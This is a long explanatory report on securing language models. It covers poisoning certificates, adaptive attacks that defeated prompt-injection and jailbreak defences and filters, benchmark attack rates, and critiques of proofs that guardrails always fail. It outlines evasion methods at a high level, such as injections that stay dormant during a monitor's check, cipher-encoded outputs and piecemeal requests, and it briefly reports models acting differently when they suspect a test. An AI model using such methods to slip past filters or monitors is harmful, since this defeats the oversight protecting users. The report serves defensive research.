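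Language models also generate text one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, point out that a DPA certificate for the tenth token is valid only if the first nine stay the same. They therefore have all the models vote on each token before generating the next.

They also separate two guarantees. Stability means that poisoning cannot change any token in the certified stretch. Validity means that poisoning cannot produce a particular harmful output, which is often what matters, since some rewordings are harmless. In the earlier vote of 140 to 80, suppose the other 30 votes all went to a harmful third answer. If the attacker has to win outright, changing the result takes 31 insertions, but making the harmful answer win takes 56, which gives it 86 votes against 84 and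 80.

Ghitu and Wicker tested this on a model that picks software tools for an agent. They divided 50,000 fine-tuning examples into 500 parts and trained an adapter on each, starting from the same billion-weight language model. For the median test case, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the agent call a different valid tool. The system chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. However, running the 500 models one after another on one chip raised the response time from 0.3 seconds to 150 seconds. Running them in parallel on enough chips could remove the delay, but the hardware would cost much more.

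This certificate covers only the fine-tuning examples, so the figure of 249 is not directly comparable to the 250 documents in Souly's study. All 500 models start from the same pretrained weights. If those weights contained a backdoor, every model might vote for the attacker's choice, and the wrong answer would get the largest possible certificate.

The guarantees were much weaker for ordinary conversation. Ghitu and Wicker split a dataset of human preferences into 20 parts and used them to train three models with 1 to 4 billion weights. With plain voting, they could guarantee that one poisoned example would not change the first tokens of a reply, about six on average. With nine poisoned examples, the guarantee covered half a token at most. Validity certificates against a chosen unsafe reply covered 20 to 25 tokens with one poisoned example and 8 or 9 with nine. Someone has to specify the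 unsafe reply in advance, so a paraphrase would need another certificate.

Neither guarantee covers attacks on the prompt. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* extends smoothing from classifiers to generative models, but smoothing typically needs tens or hundreds of thousands of noisy samples for each certificate.

### Certificates for retrieval systems and agents

Voting can also protect a system that looks up documents before answering, without training hundreds of models. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, the language model answers separately from each small group of retrieved passages, and the system combines the answers. One corrupted passage can change only its own group's answer. If eight groups split six to two, changing one answer can narrow the vote only to five to three, so the majority stands. The method has two ways of combining free-text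 answers. One of them, as Ghitu and Wicker describe it, collects keywords that occur in many of the answers and asks the model to write a final answer from them.

The guarantee applies only while few of the retrieved passages are corrupt. An attacker who fills the search results with malicious pages may exceed the limit. Splitting up the passages can also make it harder to answer a question that needs facts from two of them. *PRA-RAG* (2026) takes a related approach, combining information from several overlapping sets of three texts in a provably robust way. In its default test, the system retrieves eight texts, one of which is poisoned (20%, rounded down).

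Some recent proofs about AI agents concern the ordinary software around the language model. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a system that labels every piece of data by its source and carries the labels through each calculation. A computer-checked theorem shows, roughly, that untrusted data cannot influence results that the system treats as trusted. The guarantee does not cover what someone could learn from whether a program finishes. A malicious email might still mislead an assistant into writing a false summary of it, but the software could prevent the email's text from affecting where the assistant sends a file.

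*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) compares an agent with a reference version that follows a plan fixed before it reads anything untrusted. It proves or refutes the security of 25 example agents with defences such as spending limits and human approval. One result is that a lock on an agent's abilities must take effect before the agent reads its first untrusted document. The method does not apply to agents whose language model chooses every action as it goes, because they have no fixed plan.

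These proofs can cover an agent built on a large language model because they depend on restricting what the model's output can do, not on predicting what the model will write. Those restrictions may also prevent the agent from carrying out some legitimate requests.

### What a missing certificate implies

Verification software can prove that a property holds, find a counterexample or run out of time. If it runs out of time, the system has no certificate, but this does not show that an attack would work. Most certification methods are also conservative. Cohen and colleagues explain that such a method may fail to certify an input even when no attack within the limit could change the answer.

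DPA assumes that a single poisoned example gives the attacker complete control of a model, but in Souly's experiments even 100 poisoned documents were not enough to plant the backdoor. If a developer split the data among ten models, 250 scattered poisoned documents would put about 25 in each model's share. A vote among the models might well resist the attack, although its certificate could never cover more than five insertions. Nobody has shown this for pretraining, but Ghitu and Wicker found something similar when they used an existing attack to poison 10% of their preference data, far more than their certificates covered. In the case where the attack worked best, its success rate fell from 48.9% on a single model to 5.7% on a vote of 20 models. An attack designed to defeat the vote might have done better.

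Showing that a system is insecure requires an attack that works within the stated threat model, or a proof that one exists. Souly's team demonstrated such an attack on the models they trained. Other models that lack a certificate may or may not be secure. Researchers have also proved that certain guarantees are impossible, which is a stronger result than failing to find a certificate.

A certificate doesn't estimate how likely an attack is. That depends on factors outside the mathematics, such as who would benefit, what the attack would cost and whether the attacker would get caught. Expired domains in web image datasets were cheap to exploit, for example, but the low cost alone didn't show how often people would exploit them. An attacker who knows a certificate's limit may also choose an attack outside it.

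## Defences that failed when attackers adapted

Nobody can yet certify a language model against every input it might get from a user or a web page, so most claims about its security rest on tests. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 defences, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to make a model break its developer's rules. Most of the defences' developers had reported that almost no attacks got through. The retest used attacks designed for each defence instead of replaying old ones, and these beat most of the 12 more than 90% of the time.

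### How the twelve defences fared

Nasr's team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, mostly used programs that improve an attack by trial and error. Such a program generates some wording, tests it on the defended model, scores the result and revises the most promising versions. The team also ran a competition with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people tried to do the same by hand.

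Three of the defences change the text the model receives. Spotlighting marks the trusted parts, prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after any untrusted text, and RPO adds wording that a program has optimised to prevent harmful answers. Adaptive attacks beat spotlighting and prompt sandwiching more than 95% of the time, and RPO 98% of the time.

StruQ, MetaSecAlign and Circuit Breakers train the model on examples of attacks. MetaSecAlign reportedly failed on 2% of a standard set of injections, but the adaptive attack succeeded against it 96% of the time. StruQ and Circuit Breakers failed in every case the team tested.

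Four of the defences are filters, separate models meant to detect malicious text. The attack program got past three of them about 90% of the time or more, and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. Many of the successful injections read like routine office instructions, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block many genuine messages.

Data Sentinel and MELON each use a check designed for attackers who don't know about it. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the untrusted text, and flags the text if the model fails. Researchers got past it in every case. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same action both times, the untrusted text probably caused it. On a Llama model, an automated attack got past MELON 76% of the time without using any information about its design. With that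 information, the attack found injections that stayed inactive during the second run, and its success rate rose to 95%.

The table gives results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for AI agents. The fixed attack is a template that comes with AgentDojo, while the adaptive program could try up to 800 versions of each attack.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded | Median tries needed |
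|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor (filter) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI (filter) | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard (filter) | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |

PIGuard and MELON blocked every fixed attack, so a developer who ran only that test would have thought them perfect. The fixed attack was also misleading on an undefended GPT-5 Mini, where it never worked but the adaptive program succeeded 75% of the time.

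Some of the defences helped. PIGuard made attacks less likely to succeed and more than tripled the number of tries a successful attack took, but the agent also completed far fewer ordinary tasks. With GPT-5 Mini, spotlighting cut the adaptive attack's success rate from 75% to 47%. Nasr and colleagues believe that more computing power would have raised the rates for this model, but they didn't test that.

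A real attacker may also have less information than the researchers' program, which could see how confident each filter was. The researchers reply that they wanted to know whether the defences worked, not how much effort it took to break them. Results from the human competitors, who were not told about the defences, support this reply. Together, the competitors broke all 29 of the scenarios that the program also attempted, while the program broke 69%. The best individual who tried all 29 broke 75%, so breaking all of them took a group.

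### The same mistake with image classifiers

Researchers had already seen this happen with image classifiers. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner defeated ten methods for detecting manipulated pictures. In 2018 Anish Athalye and colleagues exposed defences that only hid the gradient, which attack programs follow to find a harmful change. These programs got stuck, but other methods could still find harmful changes. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) set out how to test defences more rigorously, and noted that attackers could often make even a model that outperforms people do no better than random guessing. A year later Florian Tramèr and colleagues circumvented 13 more defences, although the developers had tried to test them against adaptive attacks. Carlini and Tramèr later worked on *The Attacker Moves Second*.

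The error recurs because developers tune a defence on known attacks and then test it on the same attacks or similar ones. Nasr and colleagues found that many developers of language-model defences reuse fixed collections of prompts that worked on older models. A low failure rate may then show only that the defence is fitted to those prompts.

A large collection of attacks doesn't necessarily make a test more reliable. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 attacks that are all variations on five tricks, and a defence blocks every one. If the 1,000 results were independent, a tester could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of such attacks would succeed. But if all the variations on a trick succeed or fail together, the test has only five independent results, and the limit rises to about 45%. Even that limit assumes that real attackers choose their tricks the way the collection's compilers did,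 and an attacker who has studied the defence will choose differently.

Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a larger collection may contain the same attack many times over. The training that did help image classifiers used new attacks generated against the model as it learned, but it protected only against attacks of that kind.

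### What a 1% failure rate means after 500 attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

At 1% per attempt, that is 63% after 100 attempts and 99.3% after 500.

Real attempts are rarely independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, which tested Anthropic's model with strong injections. The table compares those figures with the formula's predictions.

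| Attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99.2% | 63.0% |

A likely reason for the gap is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. If an attacker has a 2% chance per attempt in half of an agent's tasks and no chance in the rest, the average is still 1%. But after 500 attempts at each task, the attacker will have succeeded in about 50% of them, instead of the 99.3% expected if every task had a 1% chance.

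The formula can also give too low a figure, because an attacker who learns from failures has a better chance on later attempts. The program that Nasr's team used against Data Sentinel did badly at first, then found a few partial successes and quickly refined them. Attackers can also reuse an attack that works. If 1% of malicious emails always fool an assistant and the rest never do, an attacker who finds one that works can send it to every user.

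### A public contest and developers' own figures

In a four-week contest on Gray Swan's website in spring 2025, almost 2,000 people tried to make AI agents break their rules. The contest used 22 models in 44 scenarios, including one in which a medical assistant had to avoid showing a user another patient's records. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 62,000 of about 1.8 million attempts succeeded. Participants repeatedly got every model to break its rules in every category of forbidden behaviour.

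Injections hidden in documents and other outside data succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed into the chat. OpenAI found a similar difference in its own model a year later, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

Zou and colleagues then chose 4,700 of the best attacks and tried them on 19 models. One attempt per behaviour produced between 20% and 60% of the forbidden behaviours, depending on the model, and ten attempts produced nearly all of them in most models. These attacks had already worked in the contest, so the rates don't represent a beginner's chances. However, the attacks also worked on models that were not in the contest. More capable models were not consistently safer.

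Some newer models do much better on tests of this kind. Developers publish the results in system cards, which describe how they tested a model. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, which gives an attack success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts. The rate was 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a rate of 5.5% for Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.8.

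According to TechFeed, a Japanese news aggregator, the benchmark has 28 scenarios and uses 1,130 attacks that work on a wide range of targets. Anthropic developed it with Gray Swan and the British and American government AI institutes. But existing attacks can't show how well Opus 5 would resist an attacker who had studied it. Nasr's team found the same weakness in earlier tests. A comparison run by an organisation with no model of its own would also be more credible.

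How often attacks succeed depends heavily on what the agent is doing and whether the developer's extra safeguards are on. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test without safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

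Developers also count successful attacks in different ways. Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 as a browser agent against an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts in each environment. New safeguards reduced the share of individual attacks that succeeded from 8.0% for the model alone to 1.4%. The test included between about 2,200 and 3,200 attacks, so 30 to 45 got through the safeguards. The 1.4% doesn't show whether these all came from one environment or from many.

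The Decoder reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If these were a random sample of what the agent will meet, a tester could be 95% confident that the true rate of successful attacks was below about 2.3%. That limit applies only to attackers like the one in the test. Similarly, Willison (2026) wrote that a more sophisticated attacker might still get through a system that had withstood 6,000 attempts, and advised against using such systems where an injection could do irreversible damage.

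Anthropic's *System Card* for Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test, but that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, also from September, as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

In October, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol a score of 97.13% against indirect injection, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). If that means each attack independently has a 2.87% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 35% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts. If the failures all come from a few weak scenarios, more attempts might barely raise the attacker's chance of success. VentureBeat compared four developers' documents from spring 2026 and found that only Anthropic showed how attack success rates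 rose with repeated attempts.

A model may also behave differently when it appears to recognise a test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's two November models more often expressed suspicion that they were being tested than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

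### Why progress is hard to measure

For image classifiers, researchers could state the problem exactly. For example, the attacker may change each colour value by at most 8 levels out of 255, and succeeds if the classifier gives the wrong label. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that problems with language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate. No formula defines a harmful answer, and attackers can write whatever they like. Programs also search text less effectively than pixel values, so the strongest attacks often come from people. A developer therefore has no standard program that reliably finds the worst case.

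Defences are also hard to score. Researchers often use a second language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. If the defence filters answers with a similar model, it can get a nearly perfect score and still miss every harmful answer the judge misses. Attack programs can also exploit automatic scoring. One program in Nasr's study earned high scores by repeating a phrase many times, which did not test the defence, so the team checked the successful attacks by hand. Companies also update their models without announcing it, which makes results hard to reproduce.

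Prompt injection is easier to score than jailbreaks because a tester can check whether the agent sent the forbidden email, but the tests change. TechFeed reports that Anthropic dropped an older benchmark because its models had nearly reached the best possible score. On an earlier Gray Swan test, attackers beat Opus 4.5 within ten attempts 33.6% of the time. On the new benchmark, they beat Opus 4.8 within 15 attempts 5.5% of the time. Because the tests differ, nobody can tell from these two rates how much of the difference is due to the model.

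Rando and colleagues discuss the objection that the field looks worse only because researchers have moved from toy problems to real ones. They also accept that newer models are generally harder to attack, but argue that security against the strongest attacks has barely improved. The paper's title makes a stronger claim. The fall from 5.5% to 2.0% between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 came from a single benchmark, so it shows an improvement against the attacks in that benchmark. It doesn't show whether a determined expert would also find Opus 5 harder to break.

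### Limiting what a deceived model can do

The 12 defences all rely on some model to resist or recognise an attack. An alternative is to assume the model will sometimes be fooled and restrict what it can do. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues did this in 2025 with a system called CaMeL.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to send a report to the client named in some meeting notes. In CaMeL, one model receives only this request and writes a short program that opens the notes, finds the client's address and sends the report. Another model, which has no access to tools, reads the notes and extracts the address. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each piece of data came from.

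If an attacker has hidden text in the notes telling the assistant to delete the user's files, the assistant won't do it, because the program has no step that deletes files and the notes can't add one. The attacker might still trick the model that reads the notes into returning a false address, so the software applies a security policy before sending anything. Since the address came from an untrusted file, the software might block the message or ask the user to confirm it.

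CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text can't add steps to the plan, and that data can't go anywhere the policies forbid. If the software and the policies are correct, these guarantees hold no matter how persuasive the injection is or how many times the attacker tries.

Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar designs out of their tests because the attacks were bound to fail in most of the scenarios they chose. Their finding that no defence withstood adaptive attacks therefore doesn't apply to these designs. They object, however, that such designs suit only a limited range of tasks and make agents noticeably less useful. For example, an agent that must carry out whatever a colleague's email asks can't plan its steps before reading the email. In its developers' tests on AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, while an undefended system completed 84%. PIGuard and Protect AI's filter reduced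 task completion far more in Nasr's tests, though the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

Someone still has to write the policies. A policy that is too loose lets data out, and one that is too strict keeps interrupting the user, who may start approving requests without reading them. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) also points out a weakness in the software, which writes its plans in a restricted form of Python with features that make it hard to guarantee where information can flow. It recommends using a language designed for security instead. Microsoft has its own system for controlling information flow in agents, called FIDES, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

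Like the certified agent system in *The LLMbda Calculus*, CaMeL can't stop a malicious document from causing the model to write a false summary. It also treats the user's request as trusted, so it doesn't protect against jailbreaks.

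## Official warnings and the impossibility proofs behind them

In January 2024 the US standards agency NIST warned that nobody had solved the problem of securing AI. In June 2026 it publicised a mathematical proof and concluded from it that the problem can't be solved. Plenty of evidence supports the first claim, including the tests in which adaptive attackers broke almost every defence they faced. The second claim is weaker, because the proof doesn't establish it.

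### NIST's position from 2024 to 2026

The 2024 warning came with an earlier edition of NIST's taxonomy of attacks. In the announcement, NIST told developers that no foolproof defence existed yet and that it could be difficult to make a model unlearn particular bad examples. Apostol Vassilev, a NIST computer scientist who worked on the taxonomy, said that theoretical problems with securing AI algorithms remained unsolved. "If anyone says differently, they are selling snake oil," he added. He also encouraged other researchers to develop better defences.

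In the March 2025 edition, Vassilev and colleagues wrote that many defences are empirical and lack provable guarantees. They cited Florian Tramèr, who had shown that detecting manipulated inputs is as hard as classifying them correctly, so a developer can't avoid the problem by adding a detector. They also cited a proof by other researchers that no detector can always recognise inputs from outside the training distribution if they overlap with inputs from inside it.

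The 2025 edition still recommends testing, because testing can close off many routes of attack and make attacks too difficult for most would-be attackers. But it suggests that organisations may need further measures if they build models with dangerous capabilities or trust them with important decisions. For instance, designers can assume that some prompt injections will work and give different permissions to models that read untrusted text. The guidance is voluntary and, by design, leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept.

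In June 2026 NIST announced Vassilev's proof that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt will make an AI system disregard them. Guardrails are the rules, filters and other controls meant to stop the system from producing forbidden content. According to the announcement, an attacker only has to find such a prompt. The next day, Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) repeated the claim without examining the proof.

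### How the proof works

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) builds on Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem. Gödel showed that a finite set of mathematical rules can't prove every true mathematical statement. The paper appeared online in December 2025 and in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026.

It uses a version of Gregory Chaitin's 1974 theorem about the length of computer programs. A very short program can print the letter "a" a million times. But a program that prints a million random letters usually has to contain nearly all the information in them, so it can't be much shorter than the letters themselves.

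Vassilev considers the set Γ of all prompts that a policy deems unacceptable and blocks. He also assumes a checker, a program that reads a statement and a proposed proof and accepts only valid proofs. The argument then has six steps:

1. Γ is infinite. Adding a harmless sentence about the weather to a blocked prompt gives a longer prompt that also belongs in Γ, so there is no longest one.
2. Choose a large number *n*. For each blocked prompt *x*, let *T* be the statement "every program that prints *x* is longer than *n* bits".
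3. *T* is true for infinitely many blocked prompts. There are fewer than 2^(*n*+1) programs of *n* bits or less, and each prints at most one prompt.
4. Write a program that searches through the blocked prompts and all possible proofs. If the checker accepts a proof of *T* for some prompt, the program prints that prompt and stops.
5. This search program is short. Writing down *n* takes about log₂ *n* bits, and the rest of the program has a fixed length. If *n* is 1,000,000 and the rest takes 10,000 bits, the program has about 10,020 bits.
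6. If the program ever printed a prompt, 10,020 bits would have been enough to print something that provably needs more than a million. That is impossible, so the search never succeeds. *T* is therefore true for infinitely many blocked prompts, but the checker can't confirm it for any of them.

This argument is sound if the checker never accepts a false proof and a program of fixed length can list the blocked prompts. Vassilev concludes from it that some adversarial prompts will get past any policy.

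### Why the prompt need not get through

The unprovable statement is about how long a program must be to print the prompt, not about the request the prompt contains or whether a filter stops it. A filter can block a message without computing the length of the shortest program that prints it. Every prompt in the argument also comes from Γ, which Vassilev defines as the set of prompts that the policy blocks.

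If a filter blocks everything, Γ contains every possible prompt, and all six steps still work. There are infinitely many prompts for which *T* is true but unprovable, but the filter blocks them all. The theorem is therefore true of a system that no prompt can break, so it can't imply that every system has a prompt that breaks it.

The objection applies to useful systems as well as to a useless filter that blocks everything. Suppose a bank's assistant accepts only the messages "balance", "recent payments" and "opening hours", and its policy forbids everything else. It blocks infinitely many prompts, so the theorem applies, but a customer can't get a fourth message through by rewording it. Vassilev defines an aligned system as one that processes acceptable prompts as well as blocking undesirable ones, but none of the six steps mentions acceptable prompts.

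On a more charitable reading, Γ contains the prompts a written policy forbids, whether or not the software catches them. As an example of a statement to check, the paper gives "x is an adversarial prompt", meaning one the policy deems unacceptable. If some forbidden prompt had no proof of being forbidden, a filter that relied on such proofs would miss it. But if this statement replaces *T*, the argument fails at step 6, because a short program can prove a prompt unacceptable and then print it without contradiction. A repaired proof would have to show that no program can recognise all the forbidden prompts, and whether that is true depends on what the policy forbids.

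Real systems limit the length of a prompt, so Vassilev adds a second theorem for a finite number of prompts. This theorem has a further problem when *n* is large enough that programs of *n* bits or less can print every blocked prompt, because *T* is then false for all of them. In that case, Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied because the checker doesn't accept *T*, but the theorem was supposed to show that there is a true statement the checker can't confirm. For smaller values of *n*, the original argument can still work, with the same gap between its result and its conclusion.

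If a system accepts only a finite set of prompts, a complete table could in principle list which to allow and which to block. A perfect filter is therefore logically possible, but the table would be too large to build. Vassilev also notes that no organisation could test every string that fits in the input. This practical limit doesn't depend on Gödel's theorem, and it is a good reason to distrust anyone who claims to have tested a chatbot completely.

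No one seems to have published a rebuttal of the proof yet, which is only weak evidence that it is correct. Its conclusion may still be true of today's chatbots, but the evidence for that comes from tests rather than from the proof.

### What a gatekeeper can guarantee

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) presents a later theorem about AI agents and states the theorem's limits more carefully. In its setup, an AI assistant writes programs and a gatekeeper decides whether each may run. A program must never perform a particular forbidden action, such as opening a safe.

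Suppose a program searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens a vault if it finds one. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which no one has proved or disproved. Running it for a million steps doesn't show what it will do on the next one. A gatekeeper can confirm that a program is unsafe by watching it open the vault, but for some safe programs it will never find a checkable proof of safety. So it can't both admit every safe program and refuse every unsafe one.

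It can still keep out every unsafe program if it may refuse some safe ones. Let *P* be the set of permitted programs, *A* the set the gatekeeper admits and *O* the set it is obliged to admit. It needs

*O* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *P*

meaning that it admits everything it must and nothing forbidden. If *O* contains every safe program, this is impossible. If *O* contains only programs of a simple, recognisable form, the gatekeeper can do it. A gatekeeper that blocks everything is the extreme case, where *O* and *A* are both empty. Pérez-Acle gives a working example in eBPF, whose verifier admits only the operating-system extensions that it can prove safe and rejects the rest.

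A simple safety rule can refuse many safe programs. In tests on tiny finite models of programs, the simplest rule admitted 71.9% of the safe models with three internal states but only 47.3% of those with five. A slower method could classify all these models exactly, so the safe ones were refused because the rule was crude.

Pérez-Acle also ran 2.2 million random programs to see how often ordinary ones cause trouble. Among the longest programs, a gatekeeper that ran each one for 8 steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones. Running them for 32 steps cut this to 0.2%, and 128 steps caught them all. But when he wrote programs to predict a particular gatekeeper's decision and do the opposite, they got past every gatekeeper that did not run them for the full time limit. An impossibility theorem may therefore matter little for ordinary inputs but a great deal when an attacker has studied the defence.

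These results concern programs, which have exact rules of behaviour. Nobody has an equally exact definition of what counts as forbidden for a filter that reads English. Such filters also commonly involve a choice between letting in some harmful requests and refusing some harmless ones, but this theorem doesn't prove that the choice is unavoidable for them.

### Limits on output filters

The 2025 taxonomy cites two earlier results about language models. In one, David Glukhov and colleagues argued in 2023 that a model screening another model's answers can't block every forbidden one, because it has to judge what an answer means.

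Suppose a user asks a chatbot to write its answer in a cipher, and the output is 200 random-looking letters. If the cipher is a one-time pad, which uses a fresh random key as long as the message, those letters could stand for any 200-letter message, and a filter that reads only the output can't determine which. A filter that also reads the request may be able to decode the answer, but only if it can follow the same instructions as the chatbot. A user can also ask for a dangerous procedure in small pieces that each look harmless, then put them together elsewhere.

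If the output is a program, the filter may have to predict what the program will do, the same problem Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper faces. This form of the argument assumes that programs can use unlimited time and memory. The cipher argument assumes that the chatbot can encode its answers accurately and the filter has to let some unreadable text through.

Neither argument applies to a system that can only choose from 20 approved replies. Its developer can read all 20 in advance, and the filter only has to check that the output is on the list. This design would work for reporting train times but not for a general chatbot. An attacker could still learn something from which reply the system chooses, for instance if "your request was denied" reveals what is in another customer's file.

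### When a small chance of misbehaviour can grow

The other result, also from 2023, is by Yotam Wolf and colleagues. As Vassilev and colleagues summarise it, if a model has any probability of behaving in an undesired way, some prompt can trigger that behaviour. Safety training that makes a behaviour rarer without removing it would then leave the model open to attack.

The argument treats the model as a mixture of two components, one that behaves well and one that behaves badly. If the bad component starts with a share α, a prompt *s* changes the odds in its favour to

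α / (1 − α) × *P*bad(*s*) / *P*good(*s*)

where *P*bad(*s*) and *P*good(*s*) are the probabilities that each component would produce the text of the prompt. This is Bayes' rule, with the prompt as evidence about which component is writing.

Suppose α is one in a million and each sentence of the attacker's prompt is twice as likely under the bad component as under the rest of the model. Twenty such sentences multiply the odds of the bad component by 2^20, or about a million, raising its share to just over half. After 27 sentences its share is above 99%. If safety training had made α a thousand times smaller, the attacker would need only about ten more sentences.

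This is a useful explanation of why long prompts can undo safety training, but it applies only if the prompt can keep making a bad component more likely and the context window is long enough for the prompt. A non-zero probability of a forbidden answer is not enough. For example, if a model ignores its prompt and gives a forbidden answer once in every thousand replies, no prompt can raise that probability, and an attacker can only keep asking.

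Real language models respond to their prompts and usually give every possible next token at least a tiny probability, so they meet the literal condition for almost any behaviour. Researchers still have to test whether they also behave like Wolf's mixture. Safety training might make a model more cautious as a suspicious prompt gets longer, so that extra sentences make the attack less likely to succeed. A separate filter could also block the prompt or the answer. The result therefore gives reason to expect that reducing a behaviour's probability won't be enough, but it doesn't guarantee a successful attack on a complete system.

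### Warnings about prompt injection

In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that prompt injection may never be fully fixed. It compared prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form meant for data such as a name. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately. Language models don't separate instructions from data within a prompt, so the NCSC advised designers to reduce the risk and limit the damage an attack can do.

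OpenAI reached a similar view the same month in a post about its Atlas browser, whose agent can act on web pages for the user. It wrote that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved, and compared it to scams and social engineering. OpenAI has since reported better test scores for its models, which is compatible with this view because a model can resist more attacks without resisting all of them.

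Both warnings depend on how current language models process text. A design that keeps untrusted text away from the agent's decisions, as CaMeL does, can offer stronger guarantees for some tasks. If someone invented a language model that reliably separated instructions from data, the comparison with SQL injection would become a reason for optimism.

### How likely real attacks are

Few attackers may exploit even a serious weakness. The 2025 taxonomy describes poisoning attacks as difficult to mount in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training. This seems to conflict with the NIST announcement a year earlier, in which Alina Oprea, who worked on both editions of the taxonomy, called most attacks on AI "fairly easy to mount". She said that controlling a few dozen training samples could be enough for poisoning.

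The two statements can both be true, since an attack may need very few samples and still fail because the attacker can't get them into the dataset. How hard that is depends on the system. Vassilev and colleagues list three real cases of poisoning: Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware. Attackers sent VirusTotal many slightly different samples of one family of ransomware, which caused the service to misclassify it. All three systems kept learning from material that outsiders could send them. Models trained on web pages have also been exposed, because attackers could cheaply buy expired domains that hosted some of those pages. Poisoning is hard to notice, so a short list of known cases doesn't show that attacks are rare.

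Attackers also tend to use simpler methods than researchers do. Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector's image classifier was uncertain about, and found 100 made to evade it. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and none appear to have used the optimisation programs common in research. But the sample could not include pages that fooled the detector completely, because it contained only pages the classifier was uncertain about.

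Simple attacks can still be numerous. In the second half of 2020, ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks, some using masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people. Prompt injection also needs little technical skill, and Help Net Security reports that it went from academic research to recurring incidents in working systems during 2025. The figures for poisoning and sophisticated evasion are therefore a poor reason to dismiss warnings about prompt injection.

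### Why an imperfect defence can be worth having

A defense can still be useful even if a skilled attacker can break it. In the June 2026 NIST announcement, Vassilev says he wants developers to keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails against each one and prepare to limit the damage when one succeeds. The aim is to make finding an attack cost more than attackers can afford.

Suppose each attempt costs an attacker $2 and has an independent 1% chance of success. The average cost of a success is then $200. A defence that reduces the chance to 0.1% raises that average to $2,000. That would deter someone who hopes to steal $500, even though the defence can still fail.

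A defence that raises the cost of finding a working prompt to $2,000 would not deter someone who hopes to steal $50,000. It also would not deter a thief seeking a smaller sum if the same prompt worked on 100 people, because the cost per victim would fall to $20. Vassilev warns that attackers who find a weakness in one company's system usually soon exploit it in others that share it. Making the first success expensive may therefore give little protection unless developers also find and block the attack quickly.

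His proof can't show how well this strategy works, because the same theorem applies before and after every update. It doesn't measure whether the next attack will take an hour or a year to find. Developers can estimate that by paying skilled people to attack each new version and recording how much time and money they need. If a new version takes more time or money to break than the last, the defence has become more useful, even if every version eventually fails.
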